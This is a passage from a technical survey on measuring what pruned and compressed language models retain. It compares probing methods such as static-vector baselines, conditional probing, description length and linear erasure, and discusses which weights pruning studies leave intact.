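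That is close to the pattern in pruned CoVe, where the part-of-speech score held steady and the scores for phrases and parse trees fell. An LSTM that had lost most of its learned grammar but still mixed in the vectors of neighbouring words might produce the same result. The estimate from borrowed baselines, that CoVe's pruned encoder must still have supplied most of its useful context, could then be correct even if the encoder had kept little linguistic knowledge. The comparison is only suggestive, since a pruned LSTM has many zero weights and a random one does not. A fairer random encoder would have the same proportion of zeros and take GloVe as its input.

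Similar problems affect newer methods that don't use labelled probes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had another language model write a description of each feature and use that description to judge where in a text the feature was active. Accurate judgements count as evidence that the feature is interpretable.

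Heap and colleagues repeated this on several altered versions of each model. One had only random weights, and another had random weights except for its trained token embeddings. In the larger models, both often scored about as well as the trained model. In a third version, they kept the trained network but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and scores fell to near chance. A consistent vector for each token therefore mattered more to these scores than a trained network did.

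Heap and colleagues could distinguish the models with a different measurement, the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features there are more abstract. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The randomised models' features were interpretable largely because they tracked individual tokens, which is the same kind of information a static vector provides.

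### Predicting a property of a neighbouring word

A researcher can also choose a task on which the word's own static vector is useless. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) trained probes to predict a property of one word from the vector of another. For example, given the vector for "questioned" in "The lawyer questioned the judge", the probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural.

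Ordinary text contains too many hints for such a probe. For example, the verb form "questions" shows that the subject is singular, and some verbs rarely have inanimate subjects. Klafka and Ettinger therefore generated five-word sentences with a fixed structure and balanced the labels. They mostly used past-tense verbs, which have the same form for singular and plural subjects. Each task had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. The tasks covered number, gender and animacy for nouns, and tense and two aspects of meaning for verbs.

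GloVe performed at chance on every word except the target, which confirmed that the other words didn't reveal the answer by themselves. GPT's vectors were also at chance for words before the target, because GPT processes text from left to right. Contextual vectors often did extremely well where they had access to the target. BERT and ELMo strongly encoded the subject's number on every word in the sentence, but BERT's accuracy on the subject's gender was only around 75 percent on words other than the subject. These patterns mostly held when Klafka and Ettinger put extra words between the probed word and the target, so they don't depend on the two being close together.

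If this test were applied to CoVe, the GloVe vectors could no longer keep the score above chance. The appended GloVe vector belongs to the probed word and carries no information about the neighbour, so any accuracy above chance has to come through the encoder. If pruning destroys the encoder's access to context, the score can fall to 50 percent. If the neighbour score collapsed while ordinary part-of-speech accuracy stayed flat, that would be strong evidence that the probe was tagging words from their static vectors.

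A steady neighbour score would be harder to interpret. The LSTM also receives the neighbour's GloVe vector, and even if it has learned nothing about grammar, it may pass on enough of that vector for the probe to tell singular from plural. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM preserved the identities of neighbouring words better than any trained one. Klafka and Ettinger compared their encoders only with GloVe, so a pruning study would need to add an untrained encoder.

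The task also stands in for the one that raised the question. An encoder could lose the subject's number from the verb's vector and still keep enough information about the previous word to tell a noun from a verb.

### Static baselines for large language models

The same doubt applies to probes of much larger models, even when the models' static vectors aren't appended to the output. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict where places are and when historical figures died. They took the probes' success as evidence that the model has learned more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with static vectors on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people.

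The simplest baseline averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a name. This loses the order of the words and can't tell apart two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article and so for each place or person. The table covers the names that have such a vector. R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

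| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | .48 / .55 | 3,480 km | .54 | 175 years |
| Static vector for the article | .79 / .79 | 2,448 km | .80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | .77 / .81 | 1,192 km | .74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | .89 / .90 | 758 km | .82 | 84 years |

Averaged word vectors explain about half of the variation, well short of either language model. The article vectors match the R² of Pythia on places and of Llama-2 on years of death, but Pythia's typical error on places is only half as large as theirs. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because they come with the right place or person already identified, which a language model has to work out from the name, and because their training text is Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Barenholtz therefore treats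 them as proof that fixed word associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair competitor to the language models.

Barenholtz found a similar pattern for sentences that describe pain. Averaged static vectors separated these from matched controls with an AUC (the chance that a random pain sentence scores above a random control) of 0.85 to 0.88. Counting keywords reached 0.73, and 25 language models reached 0.91 to 1.00. Static vectors closed about half of the gap left by keyword counting, so the keyword count was too weak a baseline to support a reviewer's conclusion that the difference was not lexical.

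One of Barenholtz's analyses also extends the split test to models in which the static vector has no block of its own. Barenholtz fitted a linear map that predicts a model's activations from the static vectors, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. This lowered Llama-2's R² on places from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, and on year of death from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing random directions that accounted for as much of the variation in the activations made almost no difference. Appending the static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01. In terms of the split, the static vectors and Llama-2's activations share much of the predictive information, and almost none is unique to the static vectors.

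Most of the information the two models share is coarse. A predictor given only a place's country reaches an R² of at least 0.96, and when Barenholtz removed country and century from the activations, both models' R² fell almost to zero. Llama-2 was better at ordering places within a country, but no representation did this well.

The subtraction shows that the two sets of vectors overlap, but it does not show where the information came from. GloVe is not part of Llama-2, which may have computed a place's country from context and produced information that GloVe also contains. On a pruned Transformer, a researcher could subtract what the model's own input embeddings predict, train a new probe on the remainder, and repeat this at each pruning level. If the remainder score fell while the full score stayed flat, that would suggest the probe increasingly depends on information the embeddings also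 hold. It would not prove this, because the subtraction also removes anything the later layers computed that resembles the embeddings.

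## Measuring what context adds beyond the word

A probe's score on a contextual vector combines what the word alone predicts with what the rest of the sentence adds. Only the second part is evidence about a pruned encoder. Researchers have tried to isolate it by subtracting a baseline score, by giving the baseline vector to the probe, and by removing the word's own information from the representation.

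### Baselined probing and its flaw

The simplest method is to train one probe on the representation φ and another on a baseline B, such as the word's static vector, and subtract their scores:

Perf(φ) − Perf(B)

Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing, and it is still common. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026), for example, compares probes on each layer of four BERT-family models with a probe on fastText vectors. It studies an Italian construction, and uses fastText rather than GloVe because vectors built from parts of words suit a language with many word endings.

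Subtracting the baseline's score is misleading when the representation lacks information that the baseline has. For example, a representation might hold the correct tag for the 8 percent of Wall Street Journal tokens whose tag differs from their word's usual one, and nothing about the other 92 percent. A probe would get the 8 percent right and could only predict the most common tag for the rest. If that tag is right for one token in eight, the probe scores about 20 percent overall, while a probe given only the word scores 92. Baselined probing gives −72 points, which makes the representation look useless for tagging even though it contains exactly what context contributes.

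### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues' remedy is to let the probe have the baseline as well:

1. Join B and φ end to end, and train a probe on [B; φ].
2. Train another probe of the same kind on [B; 0], with zeros in place of φ.
3. Subtract the score on [B; 0] from the score on [B; φ].

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

In the example this gives 100 − 92 = 8 points. The result is the same whether or not the representation repeats information that B already supplies. The zeros are a placeholder, and any constant would work.

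Zeros keep the two inputs the same length, but a probe can't overfit to them as it can to 600 varying numbers. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, point out that changing the number of dimensions changes a probe's chance of separating the classes by luck, so they replace the information they remove from a vector with random numbers. They also train every probe 50 times and treat two average scores as different only if their 99 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. For a pruned CoVe, a third probe on [B; noise] would show how much of a small difference comes from the 600 extra inputs alone.

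Hewitt and colleagues also give the method a theoretical meaning by measuring performance in bits. If a probe assigns the correct label a probability of one half, that label costs 1 bit; at one quarter it costs 2. Write H_V(Y | R) for the lowest average cost at which a family V of probes can predict the label Y from an input R. This is the loss L from the argument about CoVe's floor, expressed in bits. Usable information, or V-information, is the saving that R makes possible:

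I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Conditional probing estimates the further saving from φ when the probe already has B:

I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ)

In theory this is never negative, because the probe can ignore φ. Baselined probing estimates I_V(φ → Y) − I_V(B → Y), which has no such guarantee. Subtracting the baselined quantity from the conditional one leaves

H_V(Y | φ) − H_V(Y | B, φ) = I_V(B → Y | φ)

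which is what B would add for a probe that already has φ. It measures the word information that the representation has lost, or has kept in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

### Results for ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, using linear probes, the OntoNotes corpus for the word-level tasks and ELMo's static layer 0 as B. The figures are in bits:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
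|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On coarse part of speech, layer 1 leads layer 2 by 0.04 bits under baselined probing and by 0.02 bits under conditional probing. About half of this lead therefore came from information that layer 0 already contained. This fits Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in which the word was easier to identify from layer 1 than from layer 2.

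The differences are small. On sentiment at layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.01 below the baselined one, which can't happen with ideal probes, so differences of 0.01 elsewhere in the table may also be noise.

The result is clearer in RoBERTa-base, which has twelve contextual layers. Baselined probing suggests that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already in the input embeddings decays, while the part-of-speech information missing from them persists into deeper layers. Conditioning on the embeddings also narrows the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but doesn't change the results for named entities or sentiment.

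So a falling part-of-speech score does not necessarily mean that a layer encodes less information about context. A pruned Transformer's score can likewise fall because word identity has become harder to decode.

### What conditioning changes for CoVe

In CoVe the representation already contains the baseline. Its full vector is [g; h], where g is the GloVe vector and h the encoder's output, and the natural choice of B is g. Joining them gives [g; g; h]. A linear probe on this input computes

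W₁g + W₂g + W_h h = (W₁ + W₂)g + W_h h

and a probe on [g; h] can do the same with one matrix in place of two. The second copy of g adds nothing, so Perf([B; φ]) equals Perf(φ), and conditional and baselined probing coincide apart from training noise. The argument also covers edge probing, which begins with a linear projection.

Conditional probing requires two scores, one from a probe given both GloVe and the encoder's output and one from a probe given GloVe alone. Nikoulina and colleagues had already measured the first at each pruning level. The second doesn't depend on the pruning level, so it needs to be measured only once.

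That number would not have changed the shape of their curves. Let S₀ be the unpruned full score, S_p the score after pruning and S_lex the lexical baseline. The drop in what the encoder adds is

(S_p − S_lex) − (S₀ − S_lex) = S_p − S₀

Subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so a part-of-speech score that falls by 1 point before the subtraction still falls by 1 point after it. Nikoulina and colleagues plotted one such difference, S_p − S₀, so their graphs would have looked the same, with CoVe's part-of-speech and entity scores just as flat.

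What the baseline does provide is the scale for the retained share, on which a flat line can turn into a steep one.

Switching from F1 to bits could also change the shape of the curve, because F1 ignores how confident the probe is in a correct answer. Suppose that with an intact encoder, the probe gives the correct tag of an ambiguous word a probability of 0.95. After pruning, the probe has to rely on GloVe and gives the same tag 0.60. The answer is still right, so F1 does not change, but the number of bits needed to encode the label rises from 0.07 to 0.74. Pruning could be causing a loss of this kind in CoVe even though its scores stay flat.

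### When pruning changes the baseline

The cancellation works only because pruning left GloVe alone. In RoBERTa, pruning also removed weights from the embedding table. If B₀ and B_p are the scores on the embeddings before and after pruning, the change in what the layers add is

(S_p − B_p) − (S₀ − B₀) = (S_p − S₀) + (B₀ − B_p)

In an invented example, the full model's probing score falls from 95 to 89 after pruning, and the score for its embeddings alone falls from 88 to 84. The full model's score drops by 6 points, but the layers' contribution, which is the gap between the two scores, falls only from 7 to 5. Someone who subtracted the unpruned baseline of 88 from both full-model scores would conclude that the contribution had fallen from 7 to 1.

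Both calculations are valid, but they answer different questions. Using the pruned embeddings as B measures what the layers add to the word information still available at the input. This can overstate the layers' contribution. If pruning removes the clue that "flour" is usually a noun, and a layer infers it again from the preceding "the", the inference counts as added context even though the unpruned embeddings already contained that information. Using the unpruned embeddings as B measures what the pruned model would add for someone who still had intact word vectors. In conditional probing, this also gives the Transformer the same baseline as CoVe, since the probe can always use the intact vector by itself.

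The two methods no longer give the same result for RoBERTa, because its output does not contain a separate copy of B. Baselined probing against intact embeddings would count the damage to word identity as a loss of context, as in the example, but conditional probing would not. The choice of method therefore matters more for RoBERTa than for CoVe.

### Adding a ceiling

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a baseline is only half of the scale. A gain over the baseline also depends on how much there was to gain, so Garg adds a ceiling, the best score possible from the model's entire input. The normalised score is

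(score on [O; H] − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where H is the representation and O is a set of simple inputs that the researcher declares in advance. The numerator is conditional probing with O as the baseline. Garg calls the denominator "headroom", which is not quite the same as headroom in a pruning study, where the unpruned model's score takes the place of the ceiling.

Garg tested this on a transformer that combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The probe predicted the studies' total precision, and O was the sampling variance that each study reported. When Garg switched to data in which the results contained less information about the differences between studies, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The gap between floor and ceiling also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the normalised score stayed at 0.95. The model was still recovering nearly everything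 that a linear probe could recover from its input, although the drop in conditional gain alone would suggest that its representation had got much worse.

A pruning study uses the same test sentences throughout, so the ceiling stays fixed and can't explain a drop in score. The ceiling matters more when comparing tasks or corpora. For example, CoVe's part-of-speech score of 93.6 leaves less room for improvement than it seems to, because people reach only about 97 percent on the Wall Street Journal corpus.

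Like the retained share, Garg's ratio is unreliable when the gap is narrow. An earlier study trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only the conversation's wording reached 0.92 to 0.98. On education, the probe was one point below the wording classifier, but its normalised score was −0.24. Garg therefore compares the raw accuracies there instead of using the ratio.

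### Pimentel's information gain

Pimentel and colleagues measure the contribution of context differently. Their baseline is a control function c, which takes a contextual vector R, works out which word it belongs to, and returns a static vector for that word. The gain is how much more information R holds about the label T:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Here I is mutual information in Shannon's sense, with no restriction on the probe. They estimated it with the best perceptrons they could find, training 50 for each figure. They tested multilingual BERT on eleven languages, with two kinds of static vector. One was fastText, and the other was a vector per word that started out random and that the probe learned during its own training. These are some of the results for part of speech, in bits:

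| Language | Total uncertainty | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over learned word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

In part-of-speech tagging, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9 percent of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that this is not a very informative probing task. On grammatical relations, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, but by at most 12 percent.

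Expressing the gains as percentages of the total makes them look smaller than they are. In English, fastText leaves 0.39 bits unexplained and BERT leaves 0.23, so BERT removes about 41 percent of the uncertainty that remains with fastText. The measured gain also depends heavily on the baseline. Turkish BERT is 0.13 bits worse than fastText but 0.52 bits better than vectors learned from the probe's own small training set, which contain no useful information about words outside that set. For CoVe, GloVe is the obvious baseline because it is the encoder's input.

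A negative gain should be impossible, since a contextual vector that identifies its word contains everything a static vector could provide. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative figures to estimation error, because with limited data their probes came closer to the ideal on fastText than on BERT. Hewitt and colleagues point out that although the gain is a conditional quantity in theory, estimating it in practice requires one probe on R and another on c(R), which is baselined probing and has the same flaw. A probe on [fastText; BERT] would show whether Turkish BERT really adds nothing or whether the probe on BERT alone had trouble recovering the word.

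### The dispute over mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from their framework. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a sentence can increase the information it holds about a label. BERT's vectors come entirely from the sentence, so they can't contain more than the sentence does. They can't contain less either, if every token in every possible sentence gets a different vector, because one could then in principle work backwards from the vector to the sentence. Hence

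I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

where S is the sentence. A perfect probe would tell us how much a word's tag depends on context in English, and nothing about BERT.

This would make mutual information a poor measure of pruning damage. It would stay the same as long as the damaged encoder still gave every token a slightly different vector, and would fall only when the damage was so great that different contexts produced identical vectors.

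Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject mutual information as the measure. They give the example of a code that assigns each sentence its own integer, which has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, though hardly anyone could use it to predict a part of speech. BERT makes properties accessible, and V-information can capture this because it counts only what a stated family of probes can extract. By this measure, processing can create usable information and damage to the model can destroy it.

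The two sides are closer than they may seem. Pimentel and colleagues allow that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". They note the lack of one, with a possible exception in Xu and colleagues' theory, on which Hewitt and colleagues build. Hewitt and colleagues' position is the only workable one for a pruning study, but the answer it gives depends on V, the family of probes allowed. A study may find a loss with a linear probe and none with a perceptron, so "the encoder lost part-of-speech information" is incomplete without the kind of probe. Garg also uses the data-processing argument to explain why no probe can beat the ceiling.

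### Description length

Minimum description length, which Nikoulina and colleagues used to check CoVe's constituent scores, also counts how hard the labels are to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compute it in two ways. In the "online" version, a sender who has the vectors and their labels transmits the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors:

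1. The sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels without any compression.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, at a cost of −log₂ p for a label to which the probe gave probability p.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, until the receiver has every label.

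The "variational" version instead adds the number of bits needed to encode the probe to the number needed to encode the labels, so it penalises complicated probes. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

The number of bits needed to encode a set of tags can reveal a difference that a probe's accuracy does not. On ELMo's static layer, a perceptron scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent), but encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones.

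Voita and Titov also ran edge probing on ELMo and on a copy with random weights above the static layer. These are online code lengths in kilobits, with accuracy in brackets:

| Task | Static layer | Layer 1, random weights | Layer 1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 (91.3%) | 294 (95.7%) | 192 (97.8%) |
| Entities | 40 (92.3%) | 35 (93.5%) | 27 (95.0%) |
| Constituents | 1,149 (75.9%) | 1,081 (77.6%) | 570 (86.4%) |

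Context raises accuracy on entities by only 2.7 points but shortens the code by a third. On constituents, it raises accuracy by 10.5 points and shortens the code by half. The gain from context therefore differs less between the two tasks when measured by code length than by accuracy. Code length should also show damage to an encoder's entity information even where accuracy stays flat.

The part-of-speech row is less comforting. A random encoder over good word vectors achieves 168 of the 270 kilobits that the trained one saves, or 62 percent. Voita and Titov describe the random model's gain as less than half of the trained model's, which is true of their compression ratios but not of the bits. A pruned CoVe encoder could therefore keep much of its advantage in code length while retaining little of what it learned. (On constituents the size of the random encoder's contribution is unclear, because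 the variational code gives 877 kilobits where the online code gives 1,081.)

Hewitt and colleagues note that conditional probing also works with description length. One would compare the code length given [g; h] with the code length given g alone. But the floor under CoVe's score would not apply, because V-information depends only on the best probe in the family, whereas description length also depends on how hard that probe is to find. A ruined encoder gives the probe 600 useless numbers that it must learn to ignore, so the code given [g; h] could be longer than the code given g alone. An increase in code length after pruning may reflect this added difficulty as well as lost information.

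### Erasing the word from the vector

The opposite approach removes the word's information from the representation, usually with a linear method, and probes what remains. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, removes the vectors' components along the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection removes gender about as thoroughly as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs other information less.

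*LEACE* (2023) works out exactly what such a method has to achieve. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector, or equivalently if the vectors have zero covariance with the labels. The smallest linear edit that achieves this is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

where W rescales the vectors to have equal variance in every direction, P projects them onto the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

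Erasing word identity this way removes far too much. Each word type becomes a class, and the averages of thousands of types will generally differ along all 600 dimensions of CoVe's encoder output, so P covers the whole space and r(x) is the same for every token. A researcher could instead erase only what covaries with the 300 numbers of the GloVe vector, which would remove at most 300 dimensions. But a word's tag in context also covaries with GloVe, since it is usually the word's most common tag.

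Suppose an encoder outputs one number, +1 when a word is used as a noun and −1 when it is used as a verb, and is always correct. Suppose also that nouns and verbs are equally common and that a word's usual tag is right 92 percent of the time. Because the number covaries with the usual tag, LEACE deletes it entirely, including the information from context that is needed to tag the other 8 percent of cases correctly.

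One could instead subtract a prediction, as Barenholtz did with Llama-2. The best linear prediction from the usual tag is +0.84 or −0.84. Subtracting it leaves +0.16 or −0.16 for ordinary tokens and +1.84 or −1.84 for exceptions. This remainder is uncorrelated with the usual tag, but its sign still gives the correct tag for every token. A probe would therefore score 100 percent on the remainder, even though context contributed only 8 points.

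He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this dilemma is general. Let π₁ be the share of tokens that are nouns among words that are usually nouns, and π₀ the share among words that are usually verbs. Assume that, once we know a token's actual tag, the erased vector's average no longer depends on its usual tag. Call the averages m₁ for actual nouns and m₀ for actual verbs. The average for usually-noun words then differs from the average for usually-verb words by

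(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Erasing the usual tag requires this to be zero. Since π₁ and π₀ are far apart, m₁ must equal m₀, and a linear probe can no longer distinguish nouns from verbs. The researcher must either lose the contextual tag or leave some of the word's information in place. A variant of LEACE by He et al. removes the unwanted property separately within each task label, which preserves more of the useful signal. They tested it on photographs and chest X-rays, not on text.

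In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove another weakness of INLP: its classifier can rely on features that merely correlate with the unwanted property, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Projection then damages the correlated features too, and enough rounds of projection can destroy everything in the representation.

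Researchers can also mask the word before the model processes the sentence, so that its vector reflects only the context. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does this and then retrains the probes. This avoids editing the vectors, but it measures only what can be predicted from the neighbouring words. It cannot show whether an encoder uses "can" to choose between the two readings of "blind", because the encoder needs both words to do that.

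Erasure can remove too little as well as too much. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) tested whether speech models represent words or only the sounds in them. They predicted each vector from its speech sound, subtracted the prediction, and probed the remainder for the word. After the subtraction, a probe could still identify the sound in the middle layers about 28 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent from always guessing the most common sound. In the earliest layer of one model, HuBERT, accuracy rose from 46 to 78 percent. They could have removed more by including single-sound words when they fitted the prediction, but that risked removing the words themselves.

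Removing too much would only have strengthened their conclusion, because they were arguing that word information survives. For CoVe, however, removing too much would make the pruned encoder appear to contain less information than it does, which would seem to confirm that the part-of-speech score had come from GloVe.

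## Designing fair comparisons of pruned models

Separate probes for GloVe and the encoder can show what a single pruned model has kept. Comparing two pruned models also requires knowing which weights the researchers pruned in each. Nikoulina and colleagues pruned RoBERTa's word-embedding table but not CoVe's, and other studies also differ in whether they prune this table.

### Which weights pruning studies leave alone

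In *Dissecting Lottery Ticket Transformers*, Movva and Zhao pruned only the weights outside the embedding tables. They followed *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019), which found that translation quality fell only gradually when pruning affected nothing but the Transformer layers. Movva and Zhao report sparsity, the share of weights set to zero, both with and without the embeddings:

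| Pruning round | Sparsity, all weights | Sparsity, without embeddings | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8% | 20.0% | 28.04 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 67.2% | 27.80 |
| 7 | 66.4% | 79.0% | 27.61 |
| 8 | 66.9% | 83.2% | 27.19 |
| 9 | 72.7% | 86.5% | 27.16 |

The first figure is about 0.84 times the second in every round but the eighth, so the embeddings make up about 16 percent of the weights. The 66.9 percent in round 8 is probably a misprint for 69.9, which would fit the ratio.

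The scores for prepositions and coreference fell first, starting around round 5, when sparsity was 56.5 percent by one count and 67.2 percent by the other. By round 8, the last that Movva and Zhao probed, the linear probe's score for a preposition's function had dropped from 85.8 to 82.8. Coreference had dropped from 77.1 to 74.9, but its trend is less certain because it had already dipped to 74.3 in round 2 and recovered. GloVe does very badly on the preposition tasks, so more of the score there came from the encoder and could be lost through pruning.

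Movva and Zhao list named entity recognition among the tasks that vary with sparsity, but its scores varied little. The linear probe's score rose from 71.8 to a peak of 73.1 in round 5 and ended at 71.7, while the perceptron's went from 79.0 to 78.2. An entity score can therefore stay nearly flat without static vectors appended to the encoder's output, at least under moderate pruning. But the encoder still took its input from an intact embedding table. Proper nouns were also among the words whose vectors changed most between the unpruned and pruned encoders, with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for coordinating conjunctions.

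*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) left BERT's embeddings unpruned because the researchers were interested in the layers above. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language-understanding tasks and pruned it until its score fell to 90 percent of the original. In one experiment they pruned whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, assembled "bad" subnetworks mainly from the discarded parts, and retrained them. The bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 across the tasks, about the same as an LSTM over GloVe vectors (0.66). Prasanna and colleagues conclude that most of BERT's pretrained weights are potentially useful.

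Exempting the embeddings from pruning weakens this conclusion, because even the bad subnetworks kept BERT's trained embeddings. A randomly initialised BERT of the same size averaged only 0.52, but it presumably had random embeddings too. A model with trained embeddings and random layers would show how much of the 0.67 came from the embeddings.

Leaving the embeddings unpruned is now common practice for large language models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) prunes all linear layers "excluding the embeddings and the head, as standard". The head is the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Wanda pruning method, exempts the same two parts. Sun, Liu and colleagues say that the remaining linear layers hold around 99 percent of a large model's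 parameters. This is about right for the biggest models they tested, but in LLaMA-7B the embeddings and the head each have 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. Together they hold 262 million of the model's 6.7 billion parameters, or about 4 percent.

Wanda's formula suggests one reason to leave the embeddings out. It scores the weight that connects input j to output i as

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ measures how large input j is over a sample of text. For an embedding table, input j is 1 when the token is number j and 0 otherwise, so ‖X_j‖ is the square root of how often that token occurs in the sample. A token that never occurs would get a score of zero for all its weights, and Wanda would delete its vector first.

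More recent methods mostly follow the same practice. *ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026) keeps SparseGPT's layer-by-layer framework but changes the order in which weights are pruned, so it presumably keeps SparseGPT's exemptions as well. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists embedding width among four common pruning targets but prunes only attention heads and feed-forward channels. *COMPACT* (2025) is an exception, pruning tokens as well as channels. It argues that methods designed for large models often fail on small ones, whose parameters are distributed differently.

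By current standards, then, CoVe's intact word table is normal and RoBERTa's pruned one is unusual.

### Probes of compressed large language models

In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) studied compressed versions of Qwen2.5, LLaMA-3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how well the models' vectors predict brain scans of people listening to stories. They also trained linear probes on FlashHolmes, a collection of nearly 200 probing datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena.

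One study probed models compressed with three quantization methods. AWQ and SmoothQuant largely preserved the probe scores, while GPTQ lowered them, especially for discourse, syntax and morphology. For pruning, the study reports how well the models predict brain activity. Removing half of the linear-layer weights from Qwen2.5-3B lowered its brain-prediction score only from 0.924 to 0.907, within the margin of error.

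The published file sizes suggest that quantization left the word embedding tables at full precision. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 1.54 billion parameters, including 233 million in its word embedding table. Storing everything at 4 bits would take 0.77 gigabytes. Storing the table at 16 bits and the rest at 4 would take 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12 gigabytes, plus a little for scaling factors. The GPTQ version takes 1.15 gigabytes. The AWQ version is 0.46 gigabytes larger, almost exactly the size of a second 16-bit copy of the table.

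GPTQ lowered the probe scores even though the word embedding table was unchanged. Scores held steady under AWQ and SmoothQuant, but this result is harder to interpret because the probe may have relied on word identity for some of the tasks.

The effect of pruning on the embedding table is less clear. Oota and colleagues pruned "all linear layers". Most software implements the output head as a linear layer, but not the embedding table. Qwen2.5-3B uses one table for both, so pruning its head would also prune its input embeddings.

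Other common measures can also hide damage from pruning. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pruned language models often choose the right answer from a list but fail to produce it when asked directly. The list gives the model information that pruning can't remove, much as GloVe gives CoVe's probe a word's usual part of speech.

### Counting the weights in CoVe

The choice of which weights to count makes a bigger difference in CoVe than in Movva and Zhao's model, because CoVe has a small encoder and a large word table. Assume that each of the encoder's two LSTM layers outputs 300 numbers per reading direction, as in the original design, and ignore the offsets. An LSTM has four weight matrices per direction, each of which multiplies the input and the previous state:

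first layer: 2 × 4 × 300 × (300 + 300) = 1.44 million

second layer: 2 × 4 × 300 × (600 + 300) = 2.16 million

The encoder has 3.6 million weights in all. A GloVe table for 50,000 words has 50,000 × 300 = 15 million. Removing 60 percent of the encoder deletes 2.16 million of the 18.6 million weights, or about 12 percent of the total. The result depends heavily on the assumed vocabulary:

| Words in the GloVe table | Weights in the table | Total sparsity, 60% of encoder removed | Total sparsity, whole encoder removed |
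|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 million | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| 50,000 | 15 million | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| 2.2 million (the full release) | 660 million | 0.3% | 0.5% |

With a 50,000-word vocabulary, a CoVe model whose entire encoder had been removed would count as only 19 percent pruned. A reader might mistake this for light pruning and be impressed that the model kept its part-of-speech score.

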